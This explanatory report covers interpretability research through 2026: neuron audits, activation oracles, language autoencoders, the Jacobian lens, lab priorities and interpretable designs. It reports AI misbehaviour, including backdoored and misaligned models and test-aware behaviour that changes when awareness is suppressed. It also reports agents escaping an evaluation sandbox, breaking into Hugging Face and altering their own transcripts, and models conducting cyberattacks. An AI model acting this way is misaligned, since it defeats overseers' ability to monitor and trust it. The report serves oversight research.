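Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion about neurons in the second part of their work. They took fine-tuned models that researchers had deliberately given a known flaw and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the base model. Some models had a backdoor, which changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears in the prompt. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output.

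In these models, fine-tuning reused functions that the neurons had acquired in pretraining. Shone and Dunlap identified the neurons behind the trained behaviour and used the comparison to build auditing methods that find that behaviour from the weights. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. An auditor who works from the weights doesn't have to guess the trigger for a backdoor, which is hard to do from conversations alone.

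They also tested whether neurons could replace tools that need training. Neurons chosen by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

A developer who has thousands of labelled examples should therefore still train a classifier. Neurons are more useful when nobody has examples of a behaviour yet, as is often the case after a new round of reinforcement learning.

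Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that it fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap also examined publicly available models that had gone through this process. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and those that generalised seemed to work much like a backdoor. The models' answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but examining their neurons helped show how they were suppressing it.

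But developers usually give models these planted behaviours by briefly training them on example texts. Reinforcement learning at a frontier company can involve a huge number of attempts at difficult tasks, which leaves much more room for something new to develop. The reuse of what the model already has in brief training makes similar reuse in large-scale reinforcement learning more plausible, but doesn't establish it.

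Cammarata's audit offers some indirect evidence about neurons after reinforcement learning. He estimated that 90% of poles have one main function in Qwen3-32B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. However, Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reasoning stage with only about 4,000 problems. The company also didn't release the model's base version, so outsiders can't check whether the neurons were clearer before.

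In the missing experiment, a developer would save copies of one model throughout a long run of reinforcement learning, sample the same neurons at random from each copy, and test whether descriptions written for the first copy still predict what the neurons do in the last. It would then write new descriptions for the last copy and score those too. If the old descriptions failed but the new ones did well, training would have changed the neurons' functions without making them harder to read. If both failed, the internals would have become less readable. Measuring the monitorability of the same copies would show whether it declines along with the readability of the internals.

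## Are interpretability tools keeping pace with frontier models?

Interpretability tools have improved quickly since 2025, mainly because AI systems now do much of the interpretability work, but developers can't yet rely on these tools to catch problems in their strongest models. Anthropic doesn't consider its methods for monitoring a model's internals reliable enough to be a main safeguard, according to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a commentary on the company's research plans. The methods can still catch some problems that a reader of the model's text would miss.

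Better tools can make an unchanged model easier to interpret. In 2023, GPT-4 described most of GPT-2 XL's neurons badly, but a current model would probably describe the same neurons better. Whether interpretability gets harder in practice therefore depends on how fast the tools improve as well as on how the models change.

### Agents that run experiments

Having people examine a large model one unit at a time is too expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing GoogLeNet with crowd workers would cost $25,000, which is about $3.50 per unit. At that rate, testing the 1.33 million neurons in Gemma 3 27B would cost nearly $5 million. If an AI system could test each neuron for 10 cents, the total would be $133,000.

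The first automated interpretability systems, such as OpenAI's in 2023, mostly worked from a fixed set of examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced an open-source system of this kind for sparse autoencoder features.

An agent can also run experiments. It proposes a description of a unit, writes new text that should activate the unit if the description is right, runs the model on that text and revises the description. Agents wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested at Goodfire. Such experiments can correct mistakes that come from looking only at the text that activates a unit most strongly. For instance, an AI model had labelled one neuron in Pythia as a JavaScript neuron, and an agent that tried PHP on it would have found the label too narrow.

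Agents can also search a whole model for the parts behind a behaviour. Sina reports that Anthropic's research agents have made early progress in locating components related to alignment problems. Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce proposes a more ambitious approach in *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026). He would train an AI system on a large collection of experiments on one model, so that it could answer questions such as whether that model has an objective it wouldn't admit to. The system, which is still only a plan, would also have to produce data that tests each answer.

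An agent still tests only the hypotheses it comes up with, so it can miss a neuron's rare second function no matter how many experiments it runs.

### Models that put activations into words

Agents usually study a model's parts. Other tools describe what a single activation vector contains. *LatentQA* trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, using examples that paired activations with questions and answers.

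In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained such a model on a wider mix of tasks. The oracle is a copy of the model under study, given some additional training. A user puts activation vectors into its prompt in place of some of the words, then asks a question in English. The researchers tested it on tasks unlike its training data, such as recovering a secret word from a model that had learned to hide it.

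*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, even when the activations contain them. If an oracle doesn't mention deception, it may have a blind spot for it.

It's also hard to know when to trust an activation oracle's answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites evidence that a language model's stated confidence barely predicts whether its answer is correct, although a simple probe on its activations can. An auditor may therefore learn very little by asking an oracle how confident it is.

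Oracles have a more basic limitation. To train one, researchers need examples where they already know what the activations contain, and they know this only for fairly simple things. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided the need for known answers. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two models:

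1. A describer receives an activation vector *h* and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. A reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector *ĥ*.
3. Training rewards the describer when ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² is small, and adjusts the reconstructor to make it smaller.

The idea is that a description must contain a lot of information about the vector if someone can rebuild the vector from it. The researchers score the reconstructions by comparing their error with the error from always guessing the average vector. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

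This reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the describer might learn a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the describer for drifting too far from that style.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language.

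The researchers also tested whether the descriptions reflect information the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. This worked about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

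The method needs more compute for larger models, because the describer is as large as the model it describes. Longer texts also require more compute. If each description has 200 tokens, describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript at just one layer takes 2 million tokens of output.

### Useful descriptions full of false claims

The describer often produces false claims. Given a text about a historical dynasty, it might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these false claims usually fit the text's theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

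*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. One AI judge saw only the description. It had to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates and predict whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. Another judge compared each claim in the description with the original text.

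| Model described | Correct continuation chosen | Score for predicting the model's behaviour | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 82.7% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.4% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 84.1% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 65.1% | 76.4% |

The descriptions contain real information, since they led to the right continuation more often than the 10% expected from random guessing. But at least three quarters of their claims had no support in the text. The descriptions of Llama's activations were the most useful for identifying the continuation but by far the least useful for predicting what the model would do, so descriptions that identify a text very well can still be poor predictors of behaviour.

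The share of unsupported claims is lower in the larger Gemma model than in the smaller one, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

These percentages can overstate the error rate because the judge marks some true claims as unsupported. For example, the describer might correctly report that the model suspects it is being tested, when the text doesn't mention tests. Auditors most want to find claims like this. Invented names, however, are errors. In one case, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

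When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, confabulation and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, so a developer can't fix these problems by training for longer on the same reward. They also cite work in which autoencoders with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well but gave explanations that varied in plausibility. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related objection that a description can identify an activation without explaining it.

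True and useful statements can also go unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly narrows this to east or west. The average of east and west is zero, so the reconstructor can't guess any better than it could without the description, and the description earns no extra reward. Lek and colleagues tried also giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy leaves north and east about equally likely, the description rules out north and earns a reward. In three open models, this kept much of the gain in usefulness while confabulation increased less.

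### Representations that a model can report on

The Jacobian lens produces only a ranked list of words, so its output can't contain an invented story. Anthropic used the lens in its July 2026 study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, to investigate whether a model has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, separate from the rest of its processing.

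The question comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work on their own, and people become conscious of the small part of brain activity that the brain makes available to all these processes. The study examines only whether something in the model plays a similar role, not whether the model has experiences.

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream. About 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. The J-space is the set of vectors that a small number of these directions can combine to form. The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

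In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model said it had thought of rugby. This result alone isn't surprising, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model says.

In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers split the model's whole representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside made up only 6% to 7% of the variation. When they used just that part to swap one concept for another, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they used the rest, adjusted to the same strength, the new concept did so in 5%. A small part of the representation therefore has most of the influence on what the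 model reports it is thinking about.

The lens also showed calculations that never appeared in the text. When the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence, and the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in later layers. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, when the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost its more complex reasoning.

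If difficult reasoning has to pass through a small part of the activations that maps onto words, people can monitor that reasoning without first understanding the rest of the activations. This would be useful for models that write down less of their reasoning.

But information can affect a model's output without appearing in the lens. The researchers gave the model a passage in the past tense and asked for the next word. Its prediction fitted the tense, but "past" didn't appear in the lens until they asked when the events took place. So a monitor can't conclude that a model is ignoring something just because the lens doesn't show it. The lens might likewise miss a dangerous habit that has become automatic.

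Larger models were generally better at holding a concept in mind when told to. This might make their thoughts easier to read, because the concept appears in the lens more often, but it might also mean that larger models have more control over what the lens shows. Their control is imperfect for now, since telling models to ignore a concept made it appear less often than telling them to focus on it, but more often than giving no instruction.

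Ayonrinde and Lindsey's version of the lens gives cleaner readings, but it's less clear how to interpret the 90% or more of activation variance outside the J-space.

### Audits and incident investigations

Anthropic now uses interpretability tools to check models before release. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders indicated that the model suspected it was being tested, even when it hadn't written this. Nobody can compare such a reading with the model's actual belief, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings changed as expected. The suspicion appeared more often in test transcripts than in real conversations, and less often after they rewrote a test to make it more realistic.

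In some tests in the July study, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model showed harmful tendencies it hadn't shown before. This is more serious than awareness alone, because it means that good behaviour in a test can depend on the model recognising the test. The next step would be to measure how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour. As Cheema objected, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 contains little such measurement.

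Researchers can measure success more directly when the problem has been planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent a model that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. The agent found the root cause more often with a natural language autoencoder than with the comparison tools, and could do so without seeing the training data. In the July study, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. These tests are useful, but an auditor who knows that something is wrong will search more persistently than one who doesn't.

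Real incidents are harder to investigate. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's team has put significant effort into investigating them, including cases where Claude carried out cyberattacks on real systems. These investigations often depend on working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context led it to act.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, mainly by reading roughly 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that METR's 91-page report contains neither the word "activation" nor the word "interpretability". METR couldn't query the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

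The transcripts weren't fully reliable evidence. The agents had looked into how to alter them, and METR found that they had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Readings of the model's activations would have given the investigators something to compare with the text. Researchers can often recompute activations later by running the saved text through the model, but only if they still have access to the weights and an accurate copy of the text.

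Nobody seems to have used interpretability tools in this incident, so it doesn't show that they fail on frontier models. It also doesn't show that they were necessary, since OpenAI said that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

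For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to explain completely how models work by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

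Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and his colleagues, describes their move from ambitious reverse engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now choose problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well and that their skills give them an advantage in solving, and they test their progress empirically.

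The two leading teams give more varied reasons for this than the growing complexity of models, and some have nothing to do with how readable a model's internals are.

Lindsey first argues that the need for interpretability has grown. Models have begun to cause real incidents that someone has to explain, and they solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes tools that read activations more urgent. The unwritten reasoning is evidence that models' text has become less informative, but it doesn't show that their activations have become harder to read.

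Nanda's main complaint is about how his team measured progress, a problem that could have arisen with a model of any size. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he recalls that the team spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve the scores of sparse autoencoders without knowing whether better scores made them more useful. He doesn't think he learned much in that time. The team made more progress once it asked what it could do with the technique.

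Some evidence suggests that interpreting models has become harder. Henry quotes the DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. A tool that explains one word after a short prompt now has to help explain hours of work by an agent, which is harder even if each neuron is as easy to read as before.

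Sina's commentary adds that researchers came to see fully reverse engineering a large model as extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible in the near term, because features interfere with one another and some behaviours arise from several mechanisms at once. Both problems were known in much smaller models.

DeepMind's team changed course before the neuron studies of late 2026, and Anthropic shifted over the year before its announcement, so their decisions may be better evidence about the methods of 2024 and 2025 than about whether neurons offer a better route. Anthropic has not dropped the older approach entirely, either. Researchers in its Fellows Program presented a new kind of sparse autoencoder in the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, and Shone and Dunlap published their neuron studies on the company's Alignment Science Blog in November.

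To show that full understanding had become harder, a team would have to apply the same method with the same effort to an older and a newer model, and get further with the older one. Neither team based its decision on such a comparison.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

In 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wanted a check, like a brain scan for AI, that would find a wide range of faults in even very advanced models, and he bet strongly that it would exist within 5 to 10 years. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

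The first goal is detection, which doesn't require fully understanding the model. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how every cell works. Anthropic's new priorities are therefore closer to Amodei's goal than its old ones were.

As of late 2026, Anthropic's interpretability tools have found real problems in its own models, including reasoning about graders that Mythos Preview never wrote down. But the tools aren't reliable enough to be a main defence, so they almost certainly don't detect most problems reliably.

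It would be hard to prove that Anthropic had reached the goal even if it had, because "most" requires a count of all the problems, including those nobody has found. Even if auditors find nine out of ten planted faults, their detection rate for natural faults could be much lower, because researchers tend to plant faults they already know how to describe.

### Who can look inside

All of these tools need access to a model's activations, and most also need its weights. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private, so outsiders can test the methods on open models but can't check what the companies report about their own models.

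Anthropic has made the methods fairly easy to test by releasing autoencoders and training code, which Lek and colleagues used to show how often the descriptions contain confabulations. The open-model descriptions were about as informative as those Anthropic had reported for Claude, with classification accuracies of 79% to 86%, compared with 78% to 86% for Claude. That makes the Claude figures more credible, but Anthropic hasn't released its code for the Claude evaluation, so the two tests may differ in detail.

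Anthropic also published commentary on the July study by outside experts it had invited, including two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory behind the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they discussed the study with Lindsey over several rounds and that Anthropic changed it partly in response to their questions. Such criticism can improve an experiment, but it can't replace independent replication on the same model.

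METR's investigation shows that outsiders can lack this access even inside a company's offices. Closer partnerships might help some of them. The Information reported talks between OpenAI and Goodfire that could have let Goodfire, a specialist company, study OpenAI's models, though researchers elsewhere would still depend on what the two companies chose to publish.

Amodei suggested in 2025 that governments require developers to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed requiring the tests themselves, because the field was too young for a law to specify what they should involve. Disclosure would let outsiders compare companies' practices and criticise weak methods, but they still couldn't run a second test on the same model.

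## Can large models be built to be interpretable?

Developers can train models to be easier to interpret, and some models trained this way have become more readable as they grew. But the design that reveals the most about a model's workings needs at least 100 times as much computing power as an ordinary model. Another design has reached 8 billion parameters, but it makes only the last step of each prediction readable.

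Ordinary training rewards a model for its outputs, so a tangled solution scores as well as a clear one. The designs below restrict the model during training to make tangled solutions harder to learn. If that works, the difficulty of interpreting a model might grow more slowly with its size, or even fall.

### Removing most of the connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes small OpenAI models in which most of the weights are zero. The researchers trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many entries.

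To test whether this made the models easier to interpret, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the model fixed at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct token. They then counted the nonzero weights connecting each circuit's parts and took the geometric mean over the 20 tasks, which keeps a few huge circuits from dominating the result.

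The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

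Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, so a longer text dilutes the signal. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens, but only 0.01 over 200. The researchers therefore expected the model to close long nested lists wrongly, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts a mistake nobody had looked for is much better supported than a label that fits some examples.

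However, Gao and colleagues picked the three circuits they studied closely because they looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several parts that also did other things.

### What the larger sparse models gained

Making a model of fixed size sparser shrank its circuits but made its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same shrank its circuits and improved its predictions. A larger model has more places to put the same number of connections, so training can find better places for them.

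This is encouraging, but frontier models grow differently. Doubling a model's width roughly quadruples the number of weights, so if the number of nonzero weights stays the same, their share falls to about a quarter of what it was. Frontier developers add nonzero weights, and in these experiments, doing so in a model of fixed size made its circuits larger. Training on more data improved predictions but also generally enlarged the circuits. Gao and colleagues say that going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable remains a challenge.

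The researchers also used the same 20 tasks as the models grew. Smaller circuits for closing quotation marks don't show that people could understand the circuits behind abilities that only large models have. The researchers acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Better software could reduce this gap, but part of it comes from the hardware. AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks and only about 60 trillion on other work. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring. The researchers conclude that it will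 be infeasible to train frontier models this way or to fully interpret existing ones with the method.

### Limiting how many neurons are active

Researchers can also limit how many neurons are active at once, without restricting the weights. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) describes a five-layer model trained on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active on each token can affect the output.

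GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons and used the descriptions to judge which new passages would activate them. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same prediction loss and 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 66.7% for a dense model with as many neurons, so most of the gain came from the limit on activity rather than the extra neurons. Because the sample was random, the result applies to typical neurons.

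The circuits were small too. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of 50 or fewer neurons recovered 95% of the probability the model gave to its next word, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions to find out how much the limit costs. Their results roughly follow

loss = 1.696 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

where *M* is the number of neurons per layer divided by the width of the residual stream, and *K* is the number of neurons that can be active. Cutting *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. The cost is higher compared with having no limit at all. The dense model with the same loss had only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many. The sparse layer also has to calculate all 8,192 neurons to find the top eight, so it doesn't save as much computing power as a mixture-of-experts layer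 does by skipping most of its experts.

Very wide layers with few active neurons waste some of their capacity. In the main model, 3.5% of neurons were almost never active. With twice the width and the same limit on active neurons, the share rose to 22.9%.

The researchers also used the model to study how mixed neurons arise. They trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers with 8,192. Each ordinary neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. For example, one combined neurons for body parts and time expressions with others unrelated to either. This supports the idea that squeezing many features into too few neurons makes the neurons polysemantic. It doesn't show that ordinary language models have too few neurons for their features, because the small layer had to copy functions that another network had already divided among eight times as many neurons.

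### Giving each expert its own place to write

A mixture-of-experts model already activates only part of the network for each token, but its experts all write to the same entries of the residual stream, where their outputs add together. In *Mixture of Wide Experts* (November 2026), Mankash, Prasad and colleagues proposed giving each expert its own entries. Their model has 768 experts per layer and a residual stream with 768 entries, so each expert writes to one entry. The router picks 38 experts for each token, and the layer leaves the other 730 entries unchanged.

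Individual entries of the residual stream normally have no special status, because rotating the stream and the weights together doesn't change the model's output. In this design, each entry belongs to one expert within a layer, so it can have its own meaning.

An AI judge described what each entry of a layer's output responded to, then scored the description against new passages. To penalise vague descriptions, the researchers also scored how well a description written for a different entry fitted the same passages. They combined the two scores into

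specificity = (*r* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

where *r* is the score for the right description and *q* is the score for the borrowed one.

| What the judge described | Right description | Borrowed description | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts, rotated at random | 0.633 | 0.403 | 0.384 |
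| Sparse autoencoder on the dense model | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 |

The new design did about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model, without a second network. Its low score after rotation shows that the individual entries carry the meaning. The standard mixture of experts did worst. This doesn't conflict with the clearer neurons that Herbst and colleagues found inside ordinary experts, because the test measured only the layer's combined output.

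The right descriptions fitted about equally well in all the models. The models differed mainly in how well the borrowed descriptions fitted, which was worst for the two representations with only 38 active entries per token. So the gain may come mostly from having few active entries, and having separate places to write is one way to achieve that.

Readable entries may also explain only a small part of an answer. After "A right angle is 90", the model gave "degrees" a probability of 71.5%. Mankash and colleagues traced a path through four entries with labels such as "measurement numbers". Switching off all four lowered the probability to 67.0%. Switching off four random active entries from the same layers had a far smaller effect, but most of the support for the answer still came from outside the traced path.

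The models had 19 layers and were trained on 10 billion tokens. The new design reached a loss of 2.417 and the dense model 2.452 with nearly the same computing power per token, though the new design had 274 million parameters and the dense model had 104 million. The standard mixture of experts, with 364 million parameters and slightly more computing power, reached 2.22. That is 0.197 lower than the new design's loss, which means the standard mixture of experts typically gave the correct token about 22% more probability. The specificity scores come from a single trained model of each type.

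### Building in named concepts

The largest attempt is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that the company Guide Labs describes in its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The model writes in blocks of 64 tokens, starting with blanks and filling them in over several steps, though the company also tested its method on small models that write one token at a time.

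The team first built a library of 33,732 concepts and had an AI system label more than a trillion tokens of training text with them. They then put a module between the transformer's last layer and its output. It splits the final vector *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

Here *k* is a sum of directions for known concepts from the library, *u* is a similar sum for about 101,000 further concepts that the model discovers during training, and *ε* is the remainder. Training rewards the module for detecting the labelled concepts, keeping the remainder small, and preventing the known and discovered parts from duplicating each other.

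The score of a token with output weights *W* splits in the same way:

score = *k* · *W* + *u* · *W* + *ε* · *W*

For example, suppose the word "goal" gets a score of 6, with 4 from known concepts, 1.5 from discovered ones and 0.5 from the remainder. If the concept "football" supplies 3 of the 4, it accounts for half of the score. In an ordinary model, researchers would have to estimate this share with a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

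The split is exact, but it covers only the last step. The module has about 4% of the parameters, and an ordinary transformer with the other 96% determines how strongly each concept is active. If the model activated a concept for deception, the split would show how much the concept raised each word's score, but not why the model activated it.

A concept's label can also be misleading. During training, the model may start using the "football" concept to carry other information that helps its predictions, a problem called concept leakage. To prevent this, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the module's predictions with the true labels during pretraining. They phased this out before the model was finished because the true labels aren't available when the model is in use.

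The module has about 135,000 concept directions in a vector only a few thousand numbers wide, so the directions must overlap, even though the team says the module avoids superposition by design. To save parameters, the team also confined the discovered concepts to 256 dimensions, which makes them overlap even more.

### Guide Labs' scaling law

In August 2026, Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) presented a formula for how four properties of the module change as models grow:

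*m*(*P*, *D*) = *e* ± (*A*_P · *P*^(−α) + *A*_D · *D*^(−β))

Here *m* is the property, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The property approaches *e* as both grow, from above if lower values are better and from below if higher values are better. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the parameter and data terms shrink, and *A*_P and *A*_D set their sizes.

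All four properties improved with more training compute. Larger models were better at detecting the labelled concepts and at keeping known and discovered concepts separate. More data mainly improved the match between a concept's label and the words it promotes. The share of each score that comes from concepts rather than the remainder depended on both model size and the amount of data.

The formula explained 62% to 94% of the variation between models (R² of 0.62 to 0.94), compared with 49% to 75% for a simpler formula based on total compute alone. Some improvement was to be expected, because the fuller formula has five adjustable numbers and the simpler one has three. A better test is whether it can predict a new model. The researchers fitted both formulas to small models and applied them to Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much compute as the largest training budget in the fit:

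| Property | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and data | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of known and discovered concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of score from concepts (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between words and label, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

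The fuller formula predicted the share of the score slightly better than the simpler one did, but it predicted overlap and labels less well. Guide Labs reports that overlap turned out better than predicted. That is true of the simpler formula's prediction, but overlap was about two and a half times worse than the fuller formula predicted. Overlap also rose to 2.86 when the company trained the model to follow instructions, so it depends on more than size and data.

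The very low detection error is less impressive than it looks, because any given passage contains almost none of the 33,732 concepts. For a passage with ten labels, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have an error of about 0.0027.

Guide Labs presents the results as contradicting the expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. But the four measures test the company's own module, which ordinary models don't have, so they provide little evidence about whether ordinary models become harder to interpret as they grow. They also don't measure whether the transformer that feeds the module becomes easier to understand. Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the findings, because its business is interpretable models, including Steerling-8B, which it offers through a product called Clarity.

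### What a frontier developer would have to accept

The designs that reveal more of the computation have so far been tried only on smaller models:

| Design | Largest model tried | What becomes easier to read | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | All the connections | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
| Sparse Transformer | 5 layers, 256 wide | Neurons | 8 times as many neurons for the same loss |
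| Mixture of Wide Experts | 274 million parameters | What feed-forward blocks write | Loss of 2.417 instead of 2.22 for standard experts |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | The last step before the output | Labelled training data and an uncertain loss of ability |

No frontier developer would accept the cost of weight sparsity. At 100 times the computing power, a $500 million training run would cost $50 billion. Mixture of Wide Experts runs almost as fast as a dense model, but a developer who already uses standard experts would lose a lot of predictive accuracy by switching to it. Developers might accept the limit on active neurons if the penalty stays this low in larger models, but nobody has tested that on anything beyond children's stories.

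Guide Labs' module is the easiest to imagine in a frontier model. It would make up less than 1% of the parameters at that scale, and in small models the company found that the loss in performance didn't grow with size. It's harder to say how much the module reduces Steerling-8B's performance. The base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B at 48.2% but behind Llama 3 8B at 60.0% and OLMo 2 7B at 67.3%. Those models had between 2 and 16 times as much training compute and different data, so the gap can't all be due to the module. But when Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder, so that every score came entirely from concepts, the model lost enough ability that they put the remainder back. They also haven't yet trained such a model with reinforcement learning, which could teach it to use its concepts in new ways.

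A developer could also keep the frontier model as it is and train a more readable model alongside it. Gao and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training a four-layer sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. They suggest training sparse models for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take far less compute than covering everything a frontier model does. So far they have shown that such changes transfer to the dense model on only two simple coding tasks.
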